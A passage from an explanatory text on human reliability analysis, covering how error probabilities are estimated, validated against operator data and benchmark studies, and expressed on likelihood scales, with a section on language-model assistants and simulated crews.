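IDHEAS adds the effects of poor conditions, while HEART multiplies them. A driving experiment that Xing and Chang cite fits addition better. Error rates were 12% when experienced drivers did simple tasks, 21% and 25% when only experience or only complexity was unfavourable, and 32% when both were. Adding the two increases would predict 34%, and multiplying the two ratios 44%. The two rules differ much more when the conditions are severe. With unfamiliarity and time pressure both at full strength, HEART raises an error probability of 0.003 to 0.56, about seven times the 0.08 that adding the same two increases would give. One experiment cannot establish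 which rule is right for rare errors.

### Where the base rates come from

The general version of IDHEAS contains no error rates. NRC staff collect them separately, from four kinds of source:

- Simulators: SACADA, the NRC's database of crew training sessions.
- Operating records: in German nuclear plants, maintenance staff made an error about once in 490 times when operating a circuit breaker, once in 33 when connecting a test cable and once in 7 when transporting fuel assemblies.
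- Experiments: pilots who had to repeat messages from air traffic control made errors about 4% of the time at a complexity score of 4, and 30% of the time at a score of 12.
- Experts: they estimate rates for which there are few or no data.

Accident reports can help an analyst decide which conditions to consider. Xing and Chang mention that distraction made up 13% of the contributing factors in an analysis of British railway accidents. Such a figure doesn't give an error probability, because it doesn't include the number of opportunities for error.

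The NRC has arranged its data in a set of 27 tables called IDHEAS-DATA. *KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reproduces six sample rows. Four come from expert judgement, including all three with error rates below 1%. The lowest rate is 0.00035, for operators who stop collecting critical data too soon. Confirming a rate that low by observation would take more than 8,000 attempts without an error, so it is unsurprising that the lowest rates come from experts.

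### Language models as assistants

Matching a task to the right row of a table is slow, and several groups have tried using language models to do it. In KRAIL, a model reads a task description, analyses the task's context, mental demands and time limits, and proposes matching entries from IDHEAS-DATA. An expert accepts or corrects the proposals, and the program then retrieves the error rate.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on 96 entries with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five proposals. Given five worked examples, the model found the right kind of task in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the table, and the right performance shaping factor in 72% to 89%. It took less than 150 seconds per estimate and was significantly faster than a PhD student working by hand. These scores measure how well the model finds a row, and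 the right row may still contain a poor estimate.

*From Checklists to Chatbots* describes a broader test with a later model, Claude Opus 4.1. The model wrote scenarios about a ruptured steam generator tube, the kind of accident that the Halden crews faced, and then produced a full analysis with a version of IDHEAS. Two experts in the method reviewed the result. The scenarios were technically coherent, and the analysis covered the mental functions and the conditions that influence them. Only data from operators can establish whether the analysis's probabilities are right, because an expert review can only check whether it follows the method.

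Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, lists failures to expect when analysts use large language models without constraints, including unsupported assumptions about the plant and plausible but unreviewed numbers. Hildebrandt recommends using the models for support within a structured analysis. Unreviewed numbers are an especially serious risk in HRA because an invented probability of 0.003 looks the same as one taken from a table.

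Other researchers use language models to simulate operators. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) proposes generating artificial data on operators' thinking and workload, because real samples are small for rare events. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) simulate whole crews, with three agents playing a supervisor, a coordinator and an operator in the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The simulations passed 43.5% of the checks against the historical record for Three Mile Island and 52.6% for Chernobyl. The simulated Three Mile Island crew took 134.8 minutes to correct its misreading of the situation, close to the historical 138 minutes.

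Part of that agreement is built in, because the agents' instructions describe how each person tends to behave, including how readily they defer to authority. A moderator program also sends hidden guidance to any agent that departs from what is historically plausible, for example by recovering too early. Nor can two accidents provide an error probability, because calculating one also requires cases in which crews faced similar trouble and coped.

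### What a new robot can borrow

Nuclear power has the most usable data, from simulators and maintenance records. Aviation and the railways also have some, and health care has figures for a few routine tasks, such as dispensing medicines. A new medical robot has no such history. ASME's *lessons from the past*, an interview with researchers who use a language model to search safety records, makes the same point about novel systems. They address this by drawing on similar fields with longer records.

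The TER team could have done something similar with THERP. Bell and Swain give a nominal value of 0.01 for omitting a step from a long written procedure without tick boxes, and 0.003 for misreading a meter with a needle. If the assistant at the patient's side works from such a procedure and reads such a gauge, these are starting values for forgetting to set the air pressure and for setting it wrongly. With these values, the omission is about three times as likely as the wrong setting, which matches the order of the team's own ratings.

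The match is loose, however. THERP's values are for licensed nuclear staff with at least six months in the job, under average supervision and with no emergency. A nurse who has used the robot twice meets few of those conditions, and misreading the gauge is only one way to set the pressure too high. The analyst would have to adjust for these differences by judgement, as in the HEART calculation, where two reasonable sets of proportions gave 0.023 and 0.10.

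The team could at least check a borrowed figure with a bench trial. With 300 nurses, they would expect about one error if the error probability were 0.003, about seven if it were 0.023, and about thirty if it were 0.10.

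## Tests of the calculated probabilities

In the HEART example, two analysts who agreed on almost everything put the chance of a wrong air pressure on TER at 0.023 and 0.10. Researchers have tested how large such differences get by giving several teams the same task and comparing their answers, and have also compared estimates with errors that people actually made. Disagreement alone limits accuracy, because if two estimates of one probability differ by a factor of 100, at least one must be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

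### The European benchmark exercise

*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reviews an early comparison run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, along with later tests. Fifteen teams from industry, regulators and research institutes analysed work on the systems that feed water to the steam generators of a German nuclear plant, including routine tests and the response to a loss of outside power.

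For the routine tests, the organisers removed the sources of disagreement one at a time. At first, each team used its own method and divided the work into subtasks as it saw fit. The subtasks differed too much for the teams' figures to be usefully compared. The organisers then specified two errors, failing to notice a faulty check valve and leaving vent valves open after a test. They told the teams to use mainly THERP and SLIM, a method in which experts rate the conditions of a task and the analyst converts the ratings into a probability. The estimates still differed widely.

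In the last round, the organisers specified a single error and did all the modelling themselves, so the teams only had to estimate its probability. The estimates varied less than before but still differed considerably. Some teams had used different THERP tables, and many had picked different rows from the same table. According to Boring and colleagues' summary of the exercise, estimates often differed by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) even when the modelling was the same.

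THERP gave the most consistent results across teams. THERP and SLIM also agreed well, but this is weak support for either, because some teams had used THERP values to set the scale for SLIM. The teams gave single figures without uncertainty ranges, so some estimates that looked different may have been compatible. Nobody measured how often real staff made these errors, so the exercise could not show which team's estimates were most accurate.

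### Estimates against observed error rates

Zimolong compared SLIM and THERP estimates with the performance of 48 people who ran a simulated manufacturing line and had to shut a machine down for maintenance before it failed. Zimolong varied their pay, their workload and how often the machines needed maintenance, in twelve combinations. People failed at a rate of 0.029 across all twelve. SLIM gave 0.037, and THERP gave 0.016 or 0.024, depending on whether the analyst applied a factor of two or three for the conditions.

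These are good estimates of the average, but the judges were much worse at ranking the twelve combinations of conditions by difficulty. Their ranking had a correlation of only 0.38 with the observed one. They expected workload to matter most, but pay and the frequency of maintenance had larger effects. The judges had no experience with the methods, so experts might have done better. The definition of error is also doubtful. Participants had a reason to delay the shutdown and finish more parts, so some of the errors may have been deliberate risks that failed.

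Kirwan's 1997 validation is a stronger test. It covered THERP, HEART and JHEDI, a quick screening method from the British nuclear industry. Thirty experienced analysts, ten for each method, had two days to estimate the probabilities of 30 errors. Kirwan took the errors from a database and knew the recorded rate for each. All but one of these rates came from plant operation or simulator studies. On average, 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the recorded rate. Scores ranged from 60% to 87%, according to *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk of medication errors*, a paper that applies HEART to drug administration. Bell and Holroyd note that none of the three methods outperformed the others.

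A factor of ten is a wide margin. If the true rate is 0.01, any estimate from 0.001 to 0.1 falls within it, which is the whole range that Kishani and Asadi give for human error. An analyst who answered 0.01 every time would be within a factor of ten on every task in that range. Kirwan's correlations are therefore more informative, because identical answers cannot correlate with the recorded rates. For 23 of the 30 analysts, the estimates had a statistically significant positive correlation with those rates.

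The analysts' perceived and actual accuracy overlapped by only 23%, and they were overconfident about as often as underconfident. An analyst's confidence is therefore a weak guide to which estimates to trust. The tasks resembled maintenance work, with familiar actions and rules to follow. Kirwan left out tasks that required people to solve an unfamiliar problem, so the result does not apply to diagnosing an accident.

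Maguire tested HEART outside the nuclear industry, on aircrew tasks such as landing and hovering. HEART's estimates were within a factor of ten of rates from a US Army safety database. Those rates were also partly estimates, because Maguire had to adjust them for unreported errors and work out the opportunities for error from the number of flights per year.

Sträter (2000) tested a larger set of THERP values in *Evaluation of Human Reliability on the Basis of Operational Experience*, comparing 79 entries in the THERP tables with 165 events involving human error from a database of German nuclear plants. The correlation was 0.83. About 73% of the values from the events overlapped with THERP's uncertainty ranges, and the share rose to 94% after Sträter also allowed for uncertainty in the event data.

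The agreement with THERP on the size of the probabilities is partly a result of Sträter's method. Event reports leave out the occasions on which staff did the task correctly, so Sträter could not divide errors by opportunities. Instead, Sträter counted the events in which each kind of error appeared and converted the counts into probabilities with an S-shaped curve. Sträter set the spread of that curve to give the best match with THERP.

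The fitting could not change the order of the errors, because on that curve a higher count always gives a higher probability. The agreement on order is therefore evidence, though an error may also appear in many reports because staff do the task often. The lowest probability the curve could give was about 0.0014, for an error seen in one event, so the comparison cannot check smaller THERP values.

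### Thirteen teams and the Halden crews

None of these tests covered trained crews diagnosing a serious accident, the situation for which nuclear analysts most need estimates. The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) reports a test that did. Thirteen teams of analysts, using about as many methods, predicted the performance of 14 crews at the Halden simulator without knowing the results.

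The crews faced two kinds of accident, each in an easier and a harder version. In one, a steam generator tube ruptured. In the other, the steam generators lost their water supply, and the crew had to start "bleed and feed", an emergency way of cooling the reactor, before the generators boiled dry. The analysts received the procedures and descriptions of the scenarios, the simulator and the crews. They could send written questions but could not visit the simulator. For each action, they gave a failure probability, the conditions that would affect performance most, and a description of how they expected the crews to respond.

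The organisers kept the predictions separate from the results. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the Halden staff analysed their performance without seeing the predictions. A separate group assessed the predictions before it saw how the crews had done.

Even without the highest and lowest estimates for each action, which the organisers set aside, the predictions spanned two orders of magnitude on average for the ruptured tube, and one or slightly more for the loss of water. Where the span was a factor of 100, some of the remaining teams must have been wrong by a factor of ten or more. No method was consistently high or low, so an analyst cannot ensure a cautious estimate by choosing a supposedly cautious method. ASEP, a shortened form of THERP, gave some estimates that were too low, despite its reputation for caution.

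To judge the teams' ranking, the researchers ordered the actions by difficulty, using failures, near misses and the problems they had observed. Forester, Dang and colleagues report in *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods from the International HRA Empirical Study* that the researchers agreed on this order before comparing it with the predictions. Taken together, the teams' estimates followed it for the four hardest actions in the tube scenarios but did not clearly separate the five easier ones. Many individual teams got the order wrong. Some gave actions of very different difficulty probabilities within a single order of magnitude, so even a correct order would have been little help to a plant deciding where to concentrate its efforts.

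The most serious errors in the estimates were for the hardest actions, where many teams put the probability of failure too low. In the harder version of the tube accident, 7 of the 14 crews failed to identify and isolate the ruptured steam generator as required. In the harder version of the other accident, two of the three water-level readings were faulty, and 7 of the 10 crews with usable results started bleed and feed too late. Most of the teams' estimates for this late start were nevertheless above 0.1.

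One cause was how teams treated diagnosis. Crews had to keep interpreting readings and choosing between responses as they worked, but several teams assumed that a crew would only need to carry out the steps once it had opened the right procedure. Forester, Lois and colleagues point out in *Lessons Learned on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods from the International HRA Empirical Study* that SPAR-H's starting probability for diagnosis is ten times its value for carrying out an action. An analyst who leaves out diagnosis therefore starts from about one-eleventh of the combined value. Other teams described the crews' difficulties well but did not reflect them in their numbers.

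In the simulator, all seven crews that started bleed and feed too late to keep the generators from boiling dry still started it in time to prevent damage to the reactor core. Most teams had used THERP's dependence model, in which a first failure makes a second more likely, and their estimates for the second failure were too high. After the first failure, the situation had visibly changed, which gave the crews new information. In the student data that Yang and Park analysed, however, dependence was often stronger than THERP assumes. The results may differ because of what people learn between one action and the next, which THERP's five levels do not describe directly.

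The second round of predictions was less blind than the first, because the teams saw the results for the ruptured tube before they submitted their final estimates for the loss of water. One team, which used a method called ATHEANA, adjusted its second analysis to what it had learned about the Halden crews and came very close to the observed performance. The narrower spread in the second round may therefore be partly due to knowledge of these particular crews. An analyst who has never seen the future users of a new device does not have that advantage.

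### Several teams with the same method

At Halden, only SPAR-H had two teams using it, so the researchers often could not tell whether a poor estimate came from the method or the team. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports a follow-up designed to separate the effects of method and team. Nine teams used four methods, with at least two teams for each. This time the analysts visited the plant, watched a crew train in the simulator and interviewed the instructors.

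Only four crews took part, and a simulator fault kept one from completing a scenario. The failure counts below come from *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014). The last column was calculated from each count using the same arithmetic as for error-free attempts, assuming the crews were independent.

| Scenario | Difficulty | Crews that failed | Failure probability, with 95% confidence |
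|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of cooling water to components and pump seals | Very difficult | 4 of 4 | Above 47% |
| Loss of feedwater, then a ruptured tube: one action | Difficult | 3 of 4 | Above 25% |
| Same scenario: another action | Fairly difficult to difficult | 0 of 4 | Below 53% |
| Ruptured tube without complications | Easy | 0 of 3 | Below 63% |

For most actions, estimates from teams using the same method differed by about a factor of ten or less. This was better agreement than the researchers had expected from the Halden results, but one team could still estimate 0.01 where another estimated 0.1. SPAR-H was less consistent than the other three methods.

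Most teams ranked the actions correctly, though some confused the order of the two hardest. Many again underestimated the probability of failure for the hardest action, which every crew failed. All nine teams agreed that the uncomplicated tube rupture was the easiest, but their probabilities for it varied considerably, and a couple were far below the rest. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts disagree about how often people err when conditions are good. Disagreement about this starting value affects every later adjustment.

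Analysts differed in how much time they thought an action would take, and with some methods a small difference in time changes the probability a lot. They also differed in whether they gave crews credit for noticing and correcting an error, which some withheld to be cautious. When a difficulty did not match any condition on a method's list, one analyst might stretch an existing factor to include it and another might leave it out. Interviews with the instructors added more variation because they left teams with different impressions.

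Some of the agreement was also superficial. Forester and colleagues found that some teams calculated similar probabilities for different reasons. One team might attribute most of the risk to misunderstanding the situation, and another to mistakes in carrying out the response. A plant trying to reduce the risk would improve its displays based on the first analysis, but its controls based on the second.

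The better results may come from the plant visits, the analysts' familiarity with American crews, or lessons learned at Halden, since some analysts had taken part in both studies. Because several things changed at once, the researchers could not say how much each contributed.

### Whether a factor of ten is good enough

Rae, Alexander and McDermid, in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, argue that there is too little evidence that quantitative risk assessment in general is fit for purpose. Its defenders attribute the failures to poor or misused assessments rather than the method itself. Rae and colleagues answer that this distinction helps only if people can reliably spot the flaws in a particular assessment. The tests of HRA provide some support for that answer. The people who underestimated the hardest actions included trained analysts with good information, and Kirwan's analysts could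 not tell which of their own estimates were accurate.

A spread of a factor of ten is too wide for some decisions. If a regulator accepts an error probability below 0.01, a team that calculates 0.003 will pass a design that a team calculating 0.03 will reject. The problem grows when an accident requires two human errors and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If both are too low by a factor of ten, the product is too low by a factor of 100.

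Defenders of the calculations can argue that an order-of-magnitude estimate is often enough to decide which actions need attention first. An action that fails about one time in two should come before one that fails about one time in a hundred, and no plausible correction would reverse that order. The tests support this argument when the differences are large. Most teams in the US study put the actions in nearly the right order, and most of Kirwan's analysts gave higher estimates to errors with higher recorded rates. The support is weaker for tasks of similar difficulty. The tendency to underestimate failure probabilities for the hardest actions is also a problem for ranking, because those are the most important actions to identify.

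Small differences between designs are harder to test. Researchers would need nearly 900 attempts with each design for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement from 7.3% to 4.2% that Bell and Swain calculated for their control room. None of the simulator studies included close to that many attempts.

Tests with so few crews also cannot check very small probabilities. When all 14 Halden crews succeeded at an action, the result was consistent with any failure probability from 0.0001 to 0.13, so it could not confirm a prediction of 0.001. When seven out of ten crews failed, the range spanned only a factor of two, from about 0.44 to 0.88.

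Boring and colleagues doubt that even 1,000 simulator runs could confirm an error probability of 1 in 1,000. With 14 crews, each crew would have to repeat the scenario more than 70 times to reach that number. Researchers can make a scenario harder to produce more errors, but the result then applies only to the harder scenario. Kirwan avoided the problem by using records of past errors, which is possible only for tasks that have such records.

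The HEART estimate for TER is 0.023, and a factor of ten either way gives a range of 0.0023 to 0.23. At 58 examinations a year, that would mean anywhere from one wrong setting in about seven years to 13 a year. The range is too wide to show that the step is safe, but even its lower end might justify capping the air pressure.

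## Likelihood scales, from frequent to impossible

The HEART range for a wrong pressure setting on TER, 0.0023 to 0.23, covers the levels "occasional", "probable" and "frequent" on the US military's example scale. If an analyst picks only one of these words, readers who know what it covers will infer a narrower range than the calculation supports. Many readers don't know this, because the same word stands for very different rates on different scales.

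An analyst can express a likelihood level as a single word, a sentence or a numerical range. A single word is quick to apply, but each reader has to decide what it means. A description such as "will occur several times in the life of an item" is more definite, though its meaning still depends on what counts as "several" and how long the item lasts. Analysts can check a numerical range against records, but only if they know whether it applies per use, per hour or per year.

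### A military scale with two wordings

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually cited as MIL-STD-882E, has six likelihood levels. Each level has one description for a single item and another for a fleet or inventory. An optional appendix adds example probabilities.

| Level | One item, over its life | Fleet or inventory | Example probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to occur often | Continuously experienced | 0.1 or more |
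| B Probable | Will occur several times | Will occur frequently | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| C Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | Will occur several times | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| D Remote | Unlikely, but possible | Unlikely, but reasonably expected | 0.000001 to 0.001 |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that one may assume it won't occur | Unlikely, but possible | Below 0.000001 |
| F Eliminated | Incapable of occurring | Incapable of occurring | None |

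The top three bands each span a factor of ten, but "remote" spans a factor of 1,000, and "improbable" has no lower limit. A redesign could cut a mishap's probability by a factor of 450, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 900,000, without changing its likelihood level from "remote".

The levels apply to mishaps, meaning events that cause harm or damage, but the TER analysts rated the error itself. For example, if operators make an error once in 100 attempts and one such error in 100 injures someone, the error is "probable" but the injury, at 1 in 10,000, is "remote". The scale also separates errors poorly, because most human error probabilities lie between 0.001 and 0.1, according to Kishani and Asadi, and that range covers little more than "occasional" and "probable".

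The descriptions and the numbers don't always match. A mishap with a probability of 0.05 over the life of one item is "probable" by the numbers, but only about one item in twenty would ever have it, while the description of "probable" is "several times in the life of an item". The numbers must therefore refer to some other amount of use. The appendix leaves the choice open and suggests missile firings, flight hours, miles driven and years of service, as well as the life of one item. An analyst can also choose the wrong level by reading the wrong column of descriptions, because "unlikely, but possible" means "remote" for one item and "improbable" for a fleet.

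*MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012) defines the likelihood levels in its main text by verbal descriptions, with one figure, less than one in a million for "improbable". The example numbers in its appendix derive from the previous edition. The Department of Defense generally prefers representative frequency data, and accepts the verbal descriptions where no such data exist. A programme that uses its own numerical definitions must record them. Slides from NDIA (2024), an American defence industry association, report that a review found 62 gaps in the standard and outline plans for a new edition.

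### The same words on other scales

The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), or MIL-STD-1629A, is the older military standard for FMECA, the kind of failure table that the TER team used. Its levels can instead stand for one failure mode's share of the item's total failure probability. A "frequent" mode accounts for more than 20% of the total, a "reasonably probable" one for 10% to 20%, an "occasional" one for 1% to 10%, a "remote" one for 0.1% to 1%, and an "extremely unlikely" one for less than 0.1%.

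A failure mode's share of an item's failures does not show how often the mode occurs. A mode that causes 15% of the failures is "reasonably probable" whether the item fails half the time or once in 10,000 operations. Fixing one problem can also raise the rating of another. For example, operators might make three kinds of error at a valve, with probabilities of 0.092, 0.006 and 0.002. The second accounts for 6% of the total and is "occasional". If a redesign removes the first, the second accounts for 75% and becomes "frequent", although operators make it as often as before. The standard is for hardware and recommends this approach only when failure rates are unavailable, but an analyst who borrows its levels for human error would have the same problem.

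Aviation regulators fix the unit. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expresses its probabilities per flight hour, averaged over all airplanes of a type. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on the safety of airliner systems, defines four levels:

- "Probable" conditions have a probability of about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Each airplane should expect at least one in its life.
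- "Remote" conditions have a probability of about 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. Most airplanes will never have one, but several may occur across a number of airplanes.
- "Extremely remote" conditions have a probability of about 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million. A few may occur in the life of the whole fleet.
- "Extremely improbable" conditions have a probability of about 1 in a billion or less. Nobody expects one in the life of the whole fleet.

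Because the unit is fixed, readers can check the scale's verbal descriptions against its numbers. If 1,000 airplanes each fly 50,000 hours, a condition with a probability of one in a billion per hour has about a 5% chance of occurring in the fleet, which fits its description.

This scale has the most carefully defined numbers of the three, yet the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors. Manufacturers must still consider the errors that crews could reasonably make after a failure. They may count on a crew's action only where service experience and human factors evaluations support it. The TER team also held that error probabilities could not be quantified, though the FAA allows that this may change.

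The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, publishes an example scale for airlines, airports and regulators that defines likelihood in words rather than numbers. *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (ICAO, 2023) reproduces it from the fourth edition of ICAO's safety manual. A "remote" event is unlikely but possible and "has occurred rarely". An "improbable" one is very unlikely and "not known to have occurred". Wording based on past events helps an airline with years of records, but it could mislead the developers of a new device. A prototype has no known history of errors, so an analyst who relied on the phrase "not known to have occurred" would rate every possible error "improbable". IFATCA (2026), the international federation of air traffic controllers, reported that the manual's fifth edition had been delayed until the first half of 2026.

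A sample matrix from ICAO defines likelihood in calendar time. "Remote" means once every 10 years, and the next level up, "probable", means several times a year. An event that happens every two years falls between them.

| Scale | What "remote" means |
|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E, appendix | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, in a unit the programme chooses |
| MIL-STD-1629A | 0.1% to 1% of an item's total failure probability |
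| FAA | About 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |
| ICAO, safety manual | Unlikely, but possible; has occurred rarely |
| ICAO, sample matrix | Once every 10 years |

Numbered ranks have the same problem. Many FMECA tables rate occurrence from 1 to 10, and Anderson (2001) reprints two of them side by side, Dieter's and McDermott's. McDermott gives each rank both a calendar rate and a rate per event. The last column of the table below shows how many events a day would make McDermott's two rates agree.

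| Rank | Dieter | McDermott, per event | McDermott, by calendar | Events a day for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 million | Every 3 to 5 years | 270,000 to 460,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 1.7 million | Every 1 to 3 years | 1,500 to 4,600 |
| 4 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 16,667 | Once a year | 46 |
| 7 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 | Once a month | 3 |
| 9 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | Every few days | About 1 |

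The two versions match at rank 9 but differ by a factor of 5,000 at rank 2, so a team comparing its ranks with another project's has to know which table each project used. McDermott's two columns also give different ranks for most devices. If people use a device 20 times a day and make an error once in 100 uses, the error ranks 7 by the rate per event but 8 or 9 by the calendar, because it occurs every five days.

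### Per use, per device or per fleet

An error's probability on one use is only part of how often it happens. The expected number of errors is:

errors per day = probability per use × uses per day × number of devices

Suppose people make an error once in 1,000 uses of a device, and each device is used 20 times a day. On one device, the error occurs about every 50 days. Across 500 devices, it occurs about 10 times a day. Over a ten-year life, it would occur about 73 times on each device.

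If an analyst applied the military scale to this error, the rating would depend on which column they used. A probability of 0.001 per use is "occasional", but an error that happens 73 times in the life of an item, or ten times a day across a fleet, is "frequent".

The ratings also differ when the analyst rates the likelihood of harm. If one such error in 200 injures a patient, the probability of injury is 5 in a million per use, which is "remote". A hospital with one device would expect an injury about once in 27 years and would have about a 31% chance of at least one within ten years. The manufacturer, with 500 devices in use, would hear of an injury about every 20 days. That rate is close to the military standard's description of "probable" for a fleet, "will occur frequently".

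The hospital and the manufacturer could therefore rate the same error differently and both be right. A patient cares most about the risk of one examination, which does not depend on how many devices the manufacturer has sold. A regulator deciding whether to order a recall needs to know the total number of injuries. That total grows with sales, so an error rated "remote" for five prototypes may need a higher rating once there are 500 devices, even if nothing about the device or its users has changed.

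The military appendix calls for programmes to define fleet size. ICAO suggests that analysts ask how many people follow the procedure and what share of the time the equipment is in use. For a device such as TER, the safest record would contain the probability per use, the expected number of uses and the number of devices. Readers could then calculate the rate they need, which they cannot do from the word "occasional" alone.

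### Improbable, eliminated and impossible

An "improbable" mishap on the military scale can still happen. Analysts use "eliminated" only for hazards that someone identified and later removed. The TER scale ends in "impossible", which is as strong a claim as "eliminated", but the word alone does not show whether a designer has removed the hazard or an analyst finds the error hard to imagine.

Under the Department of Defense standard, no amount of "doctrine, training, warning, caution" or protective equipment can move a mishap to "eliminated". People forget their training and overlook warnings, so these measures can make an error rarer but cannot rule it out. The standard ranks them as the least effective way to reduce risk. The most effective is designing out the hazard, followed by other design changes, engineered safety features and warning devices. For the two highest levels of severity,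 programmes should avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone.

Error-free use cannot prove that an error is impossible, because it only puts an upper bound on the error's probability. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million uses without an error. At 20 uses a day, that is more than 400 years on a single device, or 300 days across a fleet of 500 if someone recorded every error.

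A claim of impossibility must be based on the design. The FAA takes this approach to certain equipment failures, which a manufacturer may leave out of the analysis if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude without hesitation that they "simply would not occur". The FAA forbids using probabilities to make that case. By the same reasoning, a human error is impossible only if the person has no means of making it in any state in which the device can operate, including with a broken part or a bypassed safeguard.

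Few of TER's errors would pass that test:

- **Setting the air pressure wrongly.** The second version of the robot has no air pressure to set, so for that version the error is eliminated. The new design still needs its own search for errors.
- **Setting the pressure too high on the first version.** If the designers capped the supply, an operator could still turn the control too far, but the pressure would stay within limits as long as the cap worked. The error would remain possible, and the likelihood of harm would depend on how often the cap fails.
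- **Setting the pressure too early.** A lock that held the valve shut until the robot was in position would prevent this, but only while the lock worked and nobody bypassed it.
- **Forgetting to set the pressure.** This cannot be impossible while a person has to do it. Automating the step would remove the omission and add a possible software failure.

The lowest level on other scales includes events that are more likely than its name suggests. MIL-STD-1629A describes the probability of an "extremely unlikely" failure as essentially zero, but the level includes failure modes that cause almost 1 in 1,000 of an item's failures. In ICAO's sample matrix, "extremely improbable" events should never happen, but their stated frequency is once every 100 years. An organisation with 50 sites would average one such event every two years if that rate applied to each site.

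### How people read probability words

In an early study of the problem, the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked 23 intelligence officers what numbers they attached to expressions common in intelligence reports. Their answers varied, as *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) recounts. Researchers have since repeated this kind of survey many times, usually by asking people to translate a word into a percentage.

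*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how people without medical training interpret words for likelihood. The averages below pool three to seven studies per word. The ranges come from the four studies that reported the spread of individual answers.

| Word | Average reading | Range of individual answers |
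|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0% to 80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 0% to 85% |
| Common | 59% | 10% to 100% |
| Very likely | 84% | 20% to 100% |

The averages are in a sensible order, but the ranges overlap so much that one person's "rare" can be more likely than another's "common". A few of the extreme answers that widen the ranges may come from people who misunderstood the question, but the average for "rare" also varied threefold between studies, from 7% to 21%.

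European drug labels are the closest comparison to safety scales because they attach words to small probabilities. On a label, "rare" means a side effect occurs in 0.01% to 0.1% of patients, so the average reading of 10% is at least 100 times too high. In two studies totaling 1,053 participants, about 70% gave a figure outside the official range for the term they saw, and errors were most common with terms for rare events. Andreadis and colleagues also found that the severity of the harm slightly changed how people read the word. On average, people put a "rare" mild event at 14% and a "rare" severe one at 10%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. If analysts do the same, their likelihood ratings may depend partly on severity, which they are supposed to rate separately.

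Patients are not safety analysts, and they usually meet a word on its own, while an analyst sees it as one level in a list. Professional experience may not help much, however. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) found the same wide spread in Dutch as in English, and people who regularly made and communicated probability estimates agreed no better than others. Language and profession can add further differences. German accountants read the probability expressions in international accounting standards as significantly lower than American accountants did, according to a study cited in *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*

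*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people agree enough on the meanings of "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to support a standard scale. "Possible" is usually included too, but some people read it as close to zero and others as close to 50%. Negative wording also makes people's numerical answers less precise, which is a problem for safety scales because "improbable" and "unlikely" describe the low end, where precision matters most. The paper also cites evidence that large language models interpret these words much as people do, but that a model's prior beliefs about the event distort its interpretation. An analyst who asks a model to assign likelihood levels should therefore define each level for it.

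A single analyst may interpret likelihood phrases fairly consistently. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* concludes that most of the variation is between people, although some studies find that one person's interpretation also changes with context. One analyst's ratings may therefore be comparable within a table but not with a colleague's. In an experiment reported in *Words or Numbers?* (2025), researchers randomly assigned participants to see uncertainties either as phrases from the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, or as matching numbers. Participants who saw the phrases translated them into very different numbers, so no single number, including an average, could represent what the group understood.

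Publishing a table that defines each word, as the climate panel does, helps only a little. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises experiments by Budescu and colleagues on the panel's scale. People's interpretations of the words matched the official ranges poorly, and giving them the table improved the match only slightly. They also interpreted terms for low probabilities as too high and terms for high probabilities as too low.

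One reason may be that people don't look at the table. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities* that readers often ignore such guidelines. In an experiment with 924 people, they compared four ways of presenting the official ranges for American intelligence reports. One of these put the range in brackets directly after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* reports a later experiment that tested this format on NATO's scale with 1,202 online participants. Versions of a hypothetical intelligence assessment used words alone, words with numerical ranges, or ranges alone. Agreement with the official meaning was significantly better in both versions with ranges than in the version with words alone. A majority of patients also preferred numbers, either alone or with words, in 10 of the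 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed.

These experiments tested whether readers understood what the writer meant, but the writer's estimate may still be wrong. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* cites evidence that people who give intuitive numerical probabilities are overconfident compared with how often they are right. A range beside the word at least makes the claim easier to challenge. If an analyst using the military scale writes "remote (1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 uses)", a colleague can see how wide the band is and ask which end the error is closer to.

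## Severity scales, from negligible to catastrophic

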